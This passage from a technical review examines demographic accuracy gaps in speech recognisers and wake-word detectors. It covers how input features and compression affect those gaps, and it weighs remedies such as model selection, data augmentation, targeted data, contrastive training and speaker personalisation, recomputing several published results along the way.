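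Large recognisers with mel inputs now do very well on Mandarin. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *FireRedASR2S* that FireRedASR2, which uses 80 log-mel bands, has an average character error rate of 2.89% on four Mandarin test sets. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which uses 128 bands, has error rates of 2.41% for Mandarin characters and 3.35% for English words on the read sentences of FLEURS, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026). Even 128 mel bands are about 20 Hz apart at 300 Hz, four times the coarser limit of 5 Hz.

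A newer model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, allows a fairer comparison because its developers used the same unit for several tonal and non-tonal languages. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives these error rates:

| Test set and unit | Tonal languages | Non-tonal languages |
|---|---|---|
| GigaSpeechBench, words | Vietnamese 8.0% | Indonesian 16.7%, Filipino 21.7%, Malay 25.0% |
| GigaSpeechBench, characters | Thai 7.8% | Korean 8.0%, Japanese 18.5% |
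| Common Voice 15, words | Vietnamese 8.4% | Spanish 3.2%, Indonesian 3.3%, Portuguese 4.5%, French 6.9% |
| Common Voice 15, characters | Thai 1.4% | Korean 0.7%, Japanese 1.4% |
| FLEURS, words | Vietnamese 4.5% | Indonesian 2.0%, English 4.7%, Malay 5.1%, Filipino 10.8% |
| FLEURS, characters | Mandarin 2.3%, Thai 5.4% | Japanese 0.4%, Korean 2.4% |

Tonal languages have the lowest error rates on GigaSpeechBench and relatively high ones on Common Voice, so they show no consistent disadvantage. The languages also differ in spelling and training data, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that mel features cannot represent tone.

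These results are weaker evidence about small devices. The developers trained Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR on about 20 million hours of audio, and its language model can use context. A keyword spotter that uses 40 frequency bands and one second of sound has neither advantage.

### Features learned from unlabelled speech

A self-supervised speech model learns from recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting hidden parts of the sound. Developers can use the output of any of its layers as features for another task. Some of these models, including wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, take the raw waveform as input, so they need no mel filter bank.

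The models' learned features preserve tone well. Shen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify Mandarin tones from each layer of several models, and tested them on syllables that had not appeared in training. Every layer outperformed MFCC and measured pitch, even in models trained only on English or French. Because the classifiers were linear, the result shows only that tone is easier to extract from the learned features, and MFCC may still contain it.

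In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) examined how several such models treat groups of English speakers. Felix Herron also led the benchmarking study on Fair-Speech. The team trained a separate one-layer recogniser on the output of each layer of each model. They used Fair-Speech and a set of voice commands that the loudspeaker manufacturer Sonos had collected from 1,038 people.

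Differences between groups appeared from the first layer. On the Sonos commands, recognition was worst for children and non-native speakers, while the gap between women and men changed little from layer to layer. A model trained only on French and one trained on 53 languages showed the same disadvantage for non-native speakers. Further training to transcribe English reduced errors, but the gaps stayed about the same size.

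The gaps were largest in the layers with the lowest overall error. Herron and colleagues describe this as an inverse relationship between accuracy and fairness, but their measure could produce much of it. They measured gaps in percentage points, which leaves little room for a gap when a recogniser fails on almost everything. Suppose one group's odds of an error are always 1.5 times another's:

| Error rate, better-served group | Error rate, worse-served group | Gap in points |
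|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 |

The early layers are nearly useless for transcription, so they would show small gaps even if they worked much worse for some groups. The pattern reversed when the researchers used the layers to identify individual speakers, possibly because the early layers do this almost perfectly, which also leaves little room for a gap.

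### Which sounds are affected?

The disadvantage extends across most speech sounds. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) studied the 25 most common phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, in Sonos recordings of 951 people. All six models tested performed poorly on the same phonemes.

They wanted to know why a model might misidentify a sound more often for one group. The model could represent that group's version of the sound in a consistently different way, or represent the group's sounds less precisely, so that they overlap with other sounds. Training the classifier on speakers from that group should reduce errors caused by a consistent difference, but not those caused by imprecision.

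Training on children's speech did not help for children, which points to imprecision rather than consistent differences in pronunciation. For every phoneme, each child's repetitions were more scattered than an adult's. African American speakers' repetitions were also more scattered than White speakers'. Training on speech from their own group helped somewhat for Asian and Latino speakers, mostly in the early layers, so consistent differences in pronunciation play a part for them.

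Some of the scatter may be measurement error. Software located the phonemes in each recording, and if it was less accurate for children or people with certain accents, their sounds would appear more scattered. The comparison by ethnicity is also less certain because only 98 speakers had an ethnicity label.

### Does a model that detects a group recognise it less accurately?

A model can encode a lot about a speaker's group without recognising that group's speech less accurately. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect speakers' attributes from each model layer. The table combines their results with the differences in phoneme scores from the 25-phoneme study.

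| Attribute | How well classifiers detect it | After training for transcription | Difference in phoneme score between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Best of all | Fades in later layers | 0.03–0.9% |
| Age | Better than chance | Fades in later layers | 2.7–4.2% |
| Dialect or first language | Better than chance | Remains | 4.5–7.7% |
| Ethnicity | Weakly or not at all | Remains where detectable | 1.9–3.5% |

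Gender is the easiest attribute to detect but has almost no effect on phoneme recognition. Models retain less information about age as they are trained for transcription, yet children's speech remains harder to recognise. Removing information about a group from a model therefore would not necessarily improve recognition for that group.

The relationship could differ within a single attribute. Attanasio and colleagues found that, across languages, gender information in Whisper's layers correlated with the gender gap, which may be a sign of this.

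The phoneme study also allows a rough comparison between mel features and raw waveforms. Whisper medium, which starts from log-mel features, had a difference of 6.3% between dialect groups and 1.9% between ethnic groups. The large English wav2vec 2.0 model, which starts from the waveform, had differences of 7.7% and 3.5%, so learning directly from the waveform does not guarantee equal treatment. The input alone may not explain Whisper's smaller gaps, because Whisper trained on much more speech.

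### What could a wake-word chip afford?

ERB and Bark filters would add almost no overhead on a small device. The designer only has to replace the stored filter weights, and 32 ERB bands produce 3,136 inputs per second of audio, compared with 3,920 for 40 mel bands. Chauhan and Pundhir measured an overhead of 1%, but they used an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, rather than a microcontroller.

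PCEN also needs little memory, since with 40 bands it stores only 40 running averages. Raising numbers to a power is slow on the simplest chips, but a designer can use a table of approximate values instead. Yuxuan Wang and colleagues introduced PCEN in 2017 specifically for keyword spotting at a distance.

LEAF has few parameters, only a few hundred according to *LEAF* (2021), but it needs far more computation. It applies every filter at every sample, and each filter has two parts. With 64 filters of 401 samples each, one second of audio at 16 kHz takes

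$$16{,}000\times 401\times 64\times 2\approx 821\text{ million multiplications}$$

Zhang and colleagues budget 60 million operations per second for the whole network on a small device. After training, however, a designer could probably approximate the learned filters with fixed weights applied to an ordinary Fourier transform. That would require about as much computation as a mel filter bank.

The CQT is less suited to wake words because fine frequency resolution requires long frames. With bands a semitone apart, it needs about 56 milliseconds of sound at 300 Hz and 168 milliseconds at 100 Hz. These long frames blur rapid changes and delay the response.

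Self-supervised models are too large for these chips. The smaller WavLM model has about 100 million parameters, about 1,800 times as many as the largest keyword spotter that Bartoli and colleagues compared. Even the speech detector that Xu and colleagues designed for small devices has 600,000 parameters and takes up 2.2 megabytes, or about 0.6 megabytes with one byte per parameter. A developer can still use a self-supervised model as a teacher to train a smaller network, since the teacher doesn't have to run on the device.

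## Does shrinking a model to fit a device widen the gaps?

Heavy compression can widen the gaps between speaker groups considerably, while light compression usually has little effect on them. In keyword spotters, the gap between women and men barely changed until pruning removed more than half the weights. In the largest version of Whisper, removing half the weights without retraining more than doubled the gap between Black and Asian speakers.

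### Why the shipped model differs from the tested one

Developers usually train and test a model on servers, then compress it to fit the device. The compressed model may have different accuracy gaps between speaker groups than the model they tested.

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, so the device can store the model in less space. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. If the weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and the allowed values are evenly spaced, 8 bits give 256 values about 0.004 apart. Four bits give 16 values about 0.067 apart, so the rounding errors are about 17 times larger. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model.

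Compression can also change which errors a detector makes. In *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU*, Jakuš and Džapo (2025) built a detector for the word "Marvin" with about 27,600 parameters. Converting it to 8-bit reduced the file from 384 to 36 kilobytes.

| | Original | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 195 wake words | 31 | 15 |
| False acceptances, out of 10,810 other clips | 64 | 309 |
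| Accuracy | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The 8-bit version responds more readily to everything, which a higher threshold might correct. Jakuš and Džapo did not compare speaker groups. But if one group's scores are generally lower than another's, a shift like this would change misses and false alarms by different amounts in each group.

### Pruning keyword spotters

Hutiri and colleagues pruned 169 of their trained models, which they had chosen for high accuracy, a small gap between women and men, or both. For each model they tried six sparsities (the share of weights set to zero, from 20% to 90%), three learning rates, two schedules and two pruning frequencies:

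$$169\times 6\times 3\times 2\times 2=12{,}168$$

Training continued for ten passes through the data during pruning, so the remaining weights could adjust. The learning rate controls how much they change at each step.

At sparsity levels up to 50%, the median changes in accuracy and reliability bias were close to zero. At 90% sparsity with the smallest learning rate, the median MCC fell by more than 0.5 and the median reliability bias rose by 0.18. If women and men had started with equal scores, a rise of that size would create a gap of about 20%.

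Part of the rise comes from the bias measure, which gives the same difference more weight when scores are low. If men start at 0.86 and women at 0.84 and both lose 0.5, the bias rises from 0.024 to 0.057, although the gap is still 0.02. For the bias to rise by the full 0.18, the scores would have to fall to roughly 0.385 and 0.315, a gap of 0.07. So the gap probably did widen, but by then these models were too inaccurate to ship.

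How Hutiri and colleagues chose the models could also have widened the gap. Some models had a small gap on the test speakers partly by luck, which further training would tend to undo. But that should also have widened the gap at 20% and 50% sparsity, where the median hardly changed.

Using larger learning rates and removing weights gradually prevented much of the damage. On Google Speech Commands, the most accurate unpruned low-latency CNN at 8 kHz had an MCC of 0.778 and a reliability bias of 0.041. The most accurate pruned versions averaged an MCC of 0.785 and a bias of 0.010 across the six sparsities. These averages are optimistic because they use only the best of 108 pruned models at each sparsity, but they show that a pruned model can be accurate and have little bias between speaker groups.

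On average, pruning raised reliability bias by about 0.026 more in the low-latency CNN than in the larger network, calculated in the same way as the effect of sample rate. Pruning also widened the gap more at 8 kHz than at 16 kHz, especially with small learning rates, but this effect was less uniform. The analysis of variance lists sample rate only in combination with dataset, network and learning rate, with a sum of squares of 1.12, compared with 23.9 for sparsity. Pruning may widen the gap more at 8 kHz because a model without the frequencies above 4 kHz makes more borderline decisions, which small changes to its weights can reverse. A developer who combines 8 kHz audio with heavy pruning may get a wider gap than their separate effects would suggest.

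The Kinyarwanda models again showed no clear trend, and learning rate affected the gap least in the two English datasets. Hutiri and colleagues offer the larger number of English clips and speakers as an explanation. The Common Voice English models also had more training steps in which to recover, because each of the ten passes covered a larger dataset (about 12,400 steps in total, against 5,400 for German, if the batch size stayed the same). Neither explanation shows why the gap widened more for the German models than for the French models, which had slightly less data. Hutiri and colleagues do not report which gender lost more accuracy.

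### Pruning Whisper

In their September 2026 compression study, Ginjala and colleagues tested five sizes of Whisper and three distilled versions. They pruned half of the weights with Wanda, a method that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of the signal it receives and removes the weights with the lowest products. They did not retrain the models afterwards.

With large-v3, WER on Fair-Speech rose by 7.9 points for Black speakers, 1.5 for Middle Eastern speakers and 0.4 for Asian speakers, and did not rise for White speakers. If each correction takes five seconds, the gap in correction time between Black and Asian speakers grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. These error rates exclude runaway transcripts, so runaway transcripts cannot explain the increase. Missing words made up 61% of the rise for Black speakers and 34% of the much smaller rise for Asian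 speakers.

Beam search, which considers several candidate transcripts before choosing one, helped only a little. With it, the gap grew from 28 to 52 seconds.

Wanda may have removed weights that matter mostly for less common kinds of speech. It measured signal strength on 128 audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. If few of those voices resembled the Black speakers in Fair-Speech, weights needed to recognise those speakers could have looked dispensable. Ginjala and colleagues propose testing this by varying the recordings.

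They also conclude that pruning does more to widen gaps in larger models. That depends on the measure:

| Whisper model | Gap before, seconds per minute | Gap after | Added seconds | Change in gap | Change in max-min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100.3 | 124.1 | 23.8 | +24% | −34% |
| Small | 58.7 | 89.2 | 30.5 | +52% | −2% |
| Medium | 37.5 | 70.5 | 33.1 | +88% | +35% |
| Large-v3 | 30.1 | 63.7 | 33.6 | +111% | +58% |

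Pruning added a similar number of seconds to the gap in the three largest models. The percentage increase is greater in larger models mainly because they start with a smaller gap. In the base model, the max-min ratio decreased even though Black speakers fell further behind, because errors grew proportionally more for Asian speakers.

Another team removed whole layers instead of individual weights. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, connected the encoder of Whisper large-v2, the half that processes sound, to a language model. They removed up to eight of its 32 layers and retrained the connection between the two parts each time. These are the word error rates on Fair-Speech:

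| Layers removed | All speakers | Black | Asian | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

Kolluri and colleagues emphasise the second row, where accuracy improved overall but fell for Black speakers. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this. However, the changes are small and come from one training run per row. Their significance test resamples recordings, so it does not account for chance variation between training runs. WER for Native American speakers fell by 2.5 points at the same step, which may also be partly chance.

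The gap widened much more after eight layers, but this differs from the Wanda result because errors nearly doubled for both Black and Asian speakers, so the ratio between them barely changed. On Common Voice, speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents also fell further behind American speakers, from 4.7 to 7.0 points, while the ratio stayed at about 1.4.

### Eight bits, four bits and runaway transcripts

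Quantisation to 8 bits has had little effect on most speaker groups. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (Palmeira Ferraz, 2024) compared Whisper's transcripts of individual sentences before and after 8-bit quantisation. The share of sentences whose WER changed by more than 5 points was about the same for women and men, and across age groups.

Quantisation affected languages less equally. In Whisper large-v2, it affected almost no sentences in the languages with the most training data, but about a quarter of sentences in languages with less than ten hours. In Whisper tiny, the smallest model, it affected almost half of all sentences. Palmeira Ferraz had too few recordings to report on accents.

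Ginjala and colleagues studied this for English and found that 8-bit models barely changed the gaps between speaker groups. Only 7 of 427 group comparisons showed a significant change, and four of those involved African accents with about 100 recordings or fewer.

Four-bit quantisation did more damage, especially to Whisper tiny. Ginjala and colleagues counted a transcript as runaway if it contained more than five repeated five-word sequences or was over three times as long as the correct text. With a 4-bit method called HQQ, these became much more common on AfriSpeech, a collection of African-accented English:

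| Accent | Recordings | Runaway before | Runaway after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanuri | 66 | 4.5% | 30.3% | 6.7 times |
| Hausa | 196 | 1.5% | 9.2% | 6.0 times |
| Yoruba | 648 | 1.2% | 6.3% | 5.1 times |
| All accents | 6,318 | 1.5% | 5.8% | 3.9 times |

The rate of runaway transcripts rose almost fourfold overall, so a large part of the increase was not specific to these three accents. The Kanuri and Hausa multipliers are imprecise because each group had only three runaway transcripts before quantisation. Even so, 20 of the 66 Kanuri recordings produced one after quantisation, which would make the recogniser frustrating to use.

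The choice of 4-bit method also mattered. In Whisper tiny, HQQ significantly increased runaway transcripts for seven of 62 accents, while NF4 did so for only one. In Whisper large-v3, HQQ caused no significant increase for any accent.

### Does distillation narrow the gaps?

Distillation reduced the max-min ratio in 21 of the 27 settings that Ginjala and colleagues tested. It increased the ratio in four, all involving the medium model and ethnic groups on Fair-Speech, and barely changed it in the other two.

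Ginjala and colleagues report that every group did worse despite the smaller ratios, and overall WER rose in all 27 settings, by as much as 31%. The 27 settings cover only three student models, tested at several precisions on several datasets, so they provide much less evidence than 27 independent results would.

An earlier study, *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024), measured associations with speaker groups in the models' internal features rather than recognition errors. It found that distillation generally increased gender bias and reduced age bias. Lin and colleagues suggest in their survey that a compressed model may have less room to encode demographic cues. But models can encode gender strongly and still recognise women's and men's speech about equally well, so these associations are a poor guide to errors.

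### From Whisper to a wake-word detector

Hutiri and colleagues and Ginjala and colleagues both found that light compression did little harm and that heavier compression could widen gaps, but the gaps widened at different levels of compression. Removing half of the weights hardly affected the gap in keyword spotters but more than doubled one gap in Whisper large-v3.

Retraining could explain much of this difference, since only the keyword spotters were retrained. But it may not help all groups equally. When Kolluri and colleagues also trained small additions to the language model, errors fell for both Black and Asian speakers, but the ratio between the two groups' errors was higher at every pruning depth. The two main studies also compared different groups. Hutiri and colleagues measured only the gap between women and men, whereas the largest effect in Whisper was between ethnic groups.

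Whisper differs from a wake-word detector in other ways that may keep its results from carrying over. Whisper large-v3 has about 56,000 times as many parameters as the "Marvin" detector. It also generates text, so compressing its weights can make it skip words or repeat a phrase, while a detector only scores a fixed set of classes. Retraining a small detector takes far less compute, so a developer has less reason to skip it.

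There is little evidence on how quantisation affects very small models. The results for Whisper tiny suggest that it might harm them, but *Wake Vision* (2024) found that 8-bit quantisation changed the F1 score of a small person-detection model by at most 0.004 on every subset of images. This may be because detecting a person in an image is an easy task. Hutiri and colleagues did not test quantisation, and Jakuš and Džapo did not compare speaker groups. López and colleagues used distillation on a wake-word detector, but to reduce accuracy gaps between speaker groups.

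A useful test would compress one detector in several ways, each time resetting its threshold on separate recordings to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. Any remaining change in each group's misses and false alarms would then come from the compression itself, not from the detector responding more or less readily.

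## Which remedies have been tested, and how well did they work?

Researchers have narrowed some gaps by choosing among trained models, changing the training recordings, adapting a detector to its owner and changing the training objective. Several remedies improved recognition for the worst-served group, but others narrowed the gap mainly by making recognition worse for the best-served group. There is little evidence for wake words, and two of the most striking results are weaker than they first appear.

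### Choosing among trained models

The remedy that requires the least extra work is to change how a model is chosen after training. Hutiri and colleagues had 864 models for each combination of dataset, network and sample rate, and some were almost as accurate as the best one but had a much smaller gap between women and men. Their rule keeps every model whose MCC is at least 98.5% of the highest MCC, then picks the one with the lowest reliability bias. The table gives MCC and reliability bias for Google Speech Commands under this rule and two simpler ones.

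| Network and sample rate | Most accurate model | Smallest gap within 1.5% of the best MCC | Smallest gap of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger CNN, 16 kHz | 0.877, bias 0.012 | 0.872, bias 0.0008 | 0.849, bias 0.0002 |
| Larger CNN, 8 kHz | 0.868, bias 0.0098 | 0.861, bias 0.0059 | 0.815, bias 0.0002 |
| Low-latency CNN, 16 kHz | 0.804, bias 0.0007 | 0.804, bias 0.0007 | 0.762, bias 0.0001 |
| Low-latency CNN, 8 kHz | 0.778, bias 0.041 | 0.775, bias 0.0018 | 0.740, bias 0.0002 |

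For the low-latency CNN at 8 kHz, the rule reduced the gap from about 4% to 0.2% and lowered overall MCC by only 0.003. Hutiri and colleagues do not give separate scores for women and men, but we can estimate them by treating the overall MCC as an average weighted by the number of test clips, 29% of which came from women. The estimates suggest that the rule narrowed the gap partly by lowering the higher-scoring group's MCC, whichever group that was. If men scored higher before the rule was applied, women's MCC rose from about 0.756 to 0.774 and men's fell from about 0.787 to 0.775. If women scored higher, men's MCC rose from about 0.769 to 0.775 and women's fell from about 0.801 to 0.776.

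If the model had been chosen only for the smallest gap, its MCC would have been 0.740, and both groups would have done worse than the worse-served group did with the most accurate model.

The rule probably looks better than it is, because Hutiri and colleagues compute accuracy and reliability bias on the held-out test set and mention no separate data for choosing the model. Picking the model with the smallest gap favours models whose gap is small by chance on that set of speakers. Suppose 30 models pass the accuracy requirement, all with a true gap of 2 points, and their measured gaps vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. There is about an even chance that at least one will show a gap below 0.2 points, and an engineer who picked it would still ship a gap of 2 points.

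The test set is also too small to confirm such tiny gaps. It contains about 5,200 clips, roughly 1,500 of them from women. At an accuracy of 78%, the standard error of the difference between women and men is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22}{1{,}516}+\frac{0.78\times0.22}{3{,}711}}\approx 0.013$$

even if every clip came from a different person. A measured gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points is therefore compatible with a true gap of 2 points in either direction.

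After pruning, reliability bias rose most in the models that Hutiri and colleagues had chosen only for their small gap. This would be expected if those gaps were small by luck, but a gap near zero can hardly shrink further anyway. A developer can avoid the selection problem by choosing the model on the validation set and reporting its gap on the test set. This would require no extra data with Google Speech Commands, which has about twice as many validation clips as test clips.

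Few developers will want to train 864 models to choose from. Hutiri and colleagues therefore recommend trying only the 48 MFCC settings described earlier, which combine two numbers of mel bands, two numbers of coefficients, four frame lengths and three frame steps. A model takes about two minutes to train, so this cuts training time from about 29 hours to about an hour and a half. Pruning the best models afterwards, as they advise, adds at most 24 runs.

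Twelve of every 48 models differ only in frame length and step, neither of which had a significant effect on the gap. Choosing among those twelve is close to retraining one model twelve times and keeping the one that scored best by chance, so using separate data for selection is even more important. The rule also works only when there are enough good candidates. For Kinyarwanda, Hutiri and colleagues could not find the three models they wanted under every rule.

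### Training without group labels

Many developers have no record of their speakers' sex or accent. López and colleagues tested remedies that do not need one, using the Spanish wake-word detector and the 47 test speakers described earlier. Sex, age and accent all affect how a voice's energy is spread across frequencies, so they reasoned that disturbing the frequencies during training might stop the detector from relying on cues that differ between groups. Each of four methods altered about 20% of the training clips:

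- Frequency masking silences a random block of up to 30 of 128 mel bands.
- FilterAugment divides the spectrum into three to nine regions and makes each louder or quieter by up to 6 decibels, a factor of four in power, with smooth transitions between them.
- FreqMixStyle shifts the average level and spread of one recording's frequencies towards those of another recording with the same label.
- Device impulse responses make a clip sound as if a different microphone had recorded it.

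FreqMixStyle calculates the new average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ from recordings $i$ and $j$ with a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\lambda\mu_i+(1-\lambda)\mu_j\qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{new}}=\lambda\sigma_i+(1-\lambda)\sigma_j$$

The fifth method was knowledge distillation. The teacher was a classifier built on w2v-BERT 2.0, a model that had learned from 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech. The small detector learned from the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities together:

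$$L=0.2\,L_{\text{labels}}+0.8\,\tau^2 D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{teacher}}^{\tau}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}^{\tau}\right)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature $\tau$, here 2, makes both sets of probabilities less extreme, so the student also learns how confident the teacher was.

These methods add work only during training, so the detector stays the same size and runs at the same speed. Developers still need labelled test speakers to check whether the gaps have narrowed.

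### Recomputing the frequency-masking result

López and colleagues recommend frequency masking and report that it reduced the gaps by 40% for sex, 84% for age and 40% for accent. They define the gap as the largest difference in F1 between any two groups. Applying that definition to their own published scores gives smaller reductions for age and accent:

| Attribute | Gap before | Gap with frequency masking | Reduction by the stated definition | Reported reduction |
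|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.0038 | 0.0023 | 39% | 40% |
| Age | 0.0129 | 0.0052 | 60% | 84% |
| Accent | 0.0092 | 0.0089 | 3% | 40% |

The reported figures appear to come from a different calculation, in which López and colleagues took the best and worst groups before the remedy and followed only those two, even when another group later became the best or worst. For accent, the two groups were central southern and northern Spain, and the difference between them fell by 40%. But after masking, non-native speakers had the highest score, so the difference between the best and worst groups hardly changed.

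The F1 of 0.9880 reported for speakers aged 21 to 30 also seems to be a misprint, because no whole number of errors in 115 wake-word clips gives that score. Three misses give 0.9868, and with that score the fixed-pair calculation gives exactly the reported 83.65%. If 0.9868 is correct, the largest difference between age groups fell by 69%.

The other reported percentages also fit whole numbers of misses, to two decimal places, if all the errors were misses. Working backwards gives these counts:

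| Training method | Men, 296 clips | Women, 204 clips | Central southern Spain, 278 clips | Northern Spain, 70 clips | Reported change in sex gap | Reported change in accent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 | | |
| Frequency masking | 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 | −40% | −40% |
| FilterAugment | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | −88% | +40% |
| FreqMixStyle | 9 | 8 | 9 | 3 | +21% | −40% |
| Device impulse responses | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 | −67% | +20% |
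| Distillation | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 | −67% | +20% |
| Distillation with frequency masking | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | −21% | +40% |
| Teacher (too large for the device) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −80% | −41% |

No remedy helped northern speakers; the small detector missed three of their wake words every time. The reported accent gap narrowed when the detector missed more wake words from central southern speakers and widened when it missed fewer. Frequency masking narrowed the sex gap because the detector missed one fewer wake word from women and two more from men.

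FilterAugment looks better than frequency masking on these counts, with 12 misses in total compared with 16 for frequency masking and 15 for the baseline. It helped both men and women. The accent gap widened only because central southern speakers did better while results for northern speakers stayed the same, though López and colleagues consider the wider gap a drawback.

These differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. Three misses out of 500 could easily come from one speaker, or from the random starting point of training, since López and colleagues report a single result for each method. The teacher improved more, from 15 misses to two, and did better for every group in the table, but distillation passed on little of that improvement.

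### Balanced and targeted data

The most obvious use of group labels is to balance the training recordings. In the French team's audiobook experiment, balancing improved recognition for women when their voices had been missing from the training data, and did not worsen it for men. But a gap remained, as it did in the keyword spotters that Hutiri and colleagues trained on balanced batches.

Balancing can also waste data, because it may require discarding recordings. Hutiri and colleagues did not train models on the Common Voice clips they discarded, so their experiment cannot show whether balancing helped one group or only removed data from the other.

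A developer can instead look for the groups for which the model is least accurate and collect more of their speech. Koudounas, Pastor and Baralis, in *Assessing Speech Model Performance*, tested this with FSC, a set of English voice commands. The task was to identify what the speaker wanted, such as turning up the heat in a bedroom. They used the program DivExplorer to search every sufficiently common combination of traits, including age, gender, speaking rate and type of command. One model did worst on men aged 22 to 40 who spoke fast, with long silences, and named no room. Its accuracy for this group was 31 points below average.

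They then retrained a model with extra clips from the subgroups where it had been least accurate. The shortfall in the table is overall accuracy minus accuracy for the worst subgroup.

| Extra training clips | Overall accuracy | Largest shortfall | Accuracy for the worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (18,506 clips in total) | 91.6% | 70.1 points | 21.5% |
| 226 chosen at random | 92.6% | 52.2 points | 40.4% |
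| 226 from the two weakest subgroups | 96.6% | 40.6 points | 56.0% |
| All 4,606 available | 93.4% | 53.2 points | 40.2% |

The worst-served subgroup clearly improved, although it may not have been the same subgroup each time. Koudounas and colleagues also used validation data to find the weak subgroups and separate test data to measure the result, which avoids the selection problem described above.

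Adding 226 randomly chosen clips increased the training data by just over 1% but reduced the shortfall by 18 points, and adding all 4,606 clips did no better. This suggests that accuracy for the worst subgroup varies a lot from one training set to the next, and some of the advantage of the targeted clips may come from the same variation.

Developers can also find poorly served groups without demographic labels. Meta's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* describes training a recogniser with automatically formed clusters of similar voices. This improved results by 10% across groups such as age, gender and ethnicity. Meta's researchers found that location and self-identified ethnicity were poor indicators of accent. Amazon's *Toward fairness in speech recognition* also describes a way to find poorly served groups automatically, and reports narrowing the accuracy gap without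 significantly reducing accuracy for the best-served group.

### Training on weak subgroups

The same Italian team also changed how a model learns about the weak subgroups. Contrastive learning trains a network to place similar recordings close together in its internal features and dissimilar ones far apart. Koudounas, Giobergia and colleagues (2024), in *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Mitigate Bias in Speech Models*, added three contrastive terms to the usual training objective:

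$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_t L_t+\lambda_s L_s+\lambda_e L_e$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The task term $L_t$ groups recordings with the same meaning, the subgroup term $L_s$ groups recordings from the same subgroup, and the error term $L_e$ separates correctly and incorrectly classified recordings within each subgroup. The constants $\lambda$ set the weight of each term.

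| Dataset | Training | Overall accuracy | Largest shortfall | Accuracy for the worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSC (English) | Ordinary | 93.4% | 53.2 points | 40.2% |
| FSC (English) | Contrastive | 98.8% | 17.6 points | 81.2% |
| ITALIC (Italian) | Ordinary | 75.7% | 47.5 points | 28.2% |
| ITALIC (Italian) | Contrastive | 79.2% | 40.2 points | 39.1% |

The remedy improved overall accuracy and improved the worst subgroup's accuracy even more. On FSC, most of the benefit came from the subgroup term. That term alone reduced the shortfall to 26.6 points, while the task term alone reduced it only to 48.7. In Italian, the task term alone made the shortfall slightly larger.

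It is less clear why the grouping works. Koudounas and colleagues say the network learns what makes each subgroup distinctive, but they also tested adversarial training, which normally pushes a network to hide group membership, and it reduced the FSC shortfall to 24.5 points. In *FairASR*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2025) likewise train a speech recogniser to suppress information about demographic groups. If emphasising and hiding group membership both help, part of the benefit may come from the extra training signal itself.

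These results are hard to apply to a wake word. Many of the subgroups depend on the command as well as the speaker, so a smaller shortfall does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between women and men or between accents. The English model also has about 90 million parameters, over 600 times as many as the OK Aura detector. The contrastive terms add no parameters and could in principle be used to train a small detector, but a small network may have too little capacity to organise its features this way.

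### Adapting a detector to its owner

A personal device mostly needs to recognise one or a few people. Many assistants prompt a new owner to say the wake word several times during setup, and a detector can use those recordings to adjust to the owner's voice. This needs no group labels, and it could help someone whose accent is too rare to form a group in the test data.

Labrador, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Keyword Spotting with Speaker Information*, tested the idea on Google's wake phrases. Their detector has 350,000 parameters. A separate network condenses a recording of the speaker into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding, from which two small layers calculate a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for the detector's intermediate values $l$:

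$$\text{FiLM}(l)=\gamma\odot l+\beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means each value has its own scale. The table gives equal error rates for the detector without an embedding, with an embedding made from the wake phrase in a setup recording, and with an embedding made from the clip the detector is classifying.

| Speakers | No embedding | From setup recording | From the current clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.93% | 1.88% | 1.57% |
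| United States | 3.74% | 3.75% | 3.41% |
| India | 3.31% | 3.26% | 2.52% |
| Australia | 0.78% | 0.67% | 0.73% |
| Great Britain | 0.60% | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Children under 12, all countries | 3.59% | 3.38% | 3.01% |
| Children under 12, India | 3.70% | 2.79% | 3.20% |

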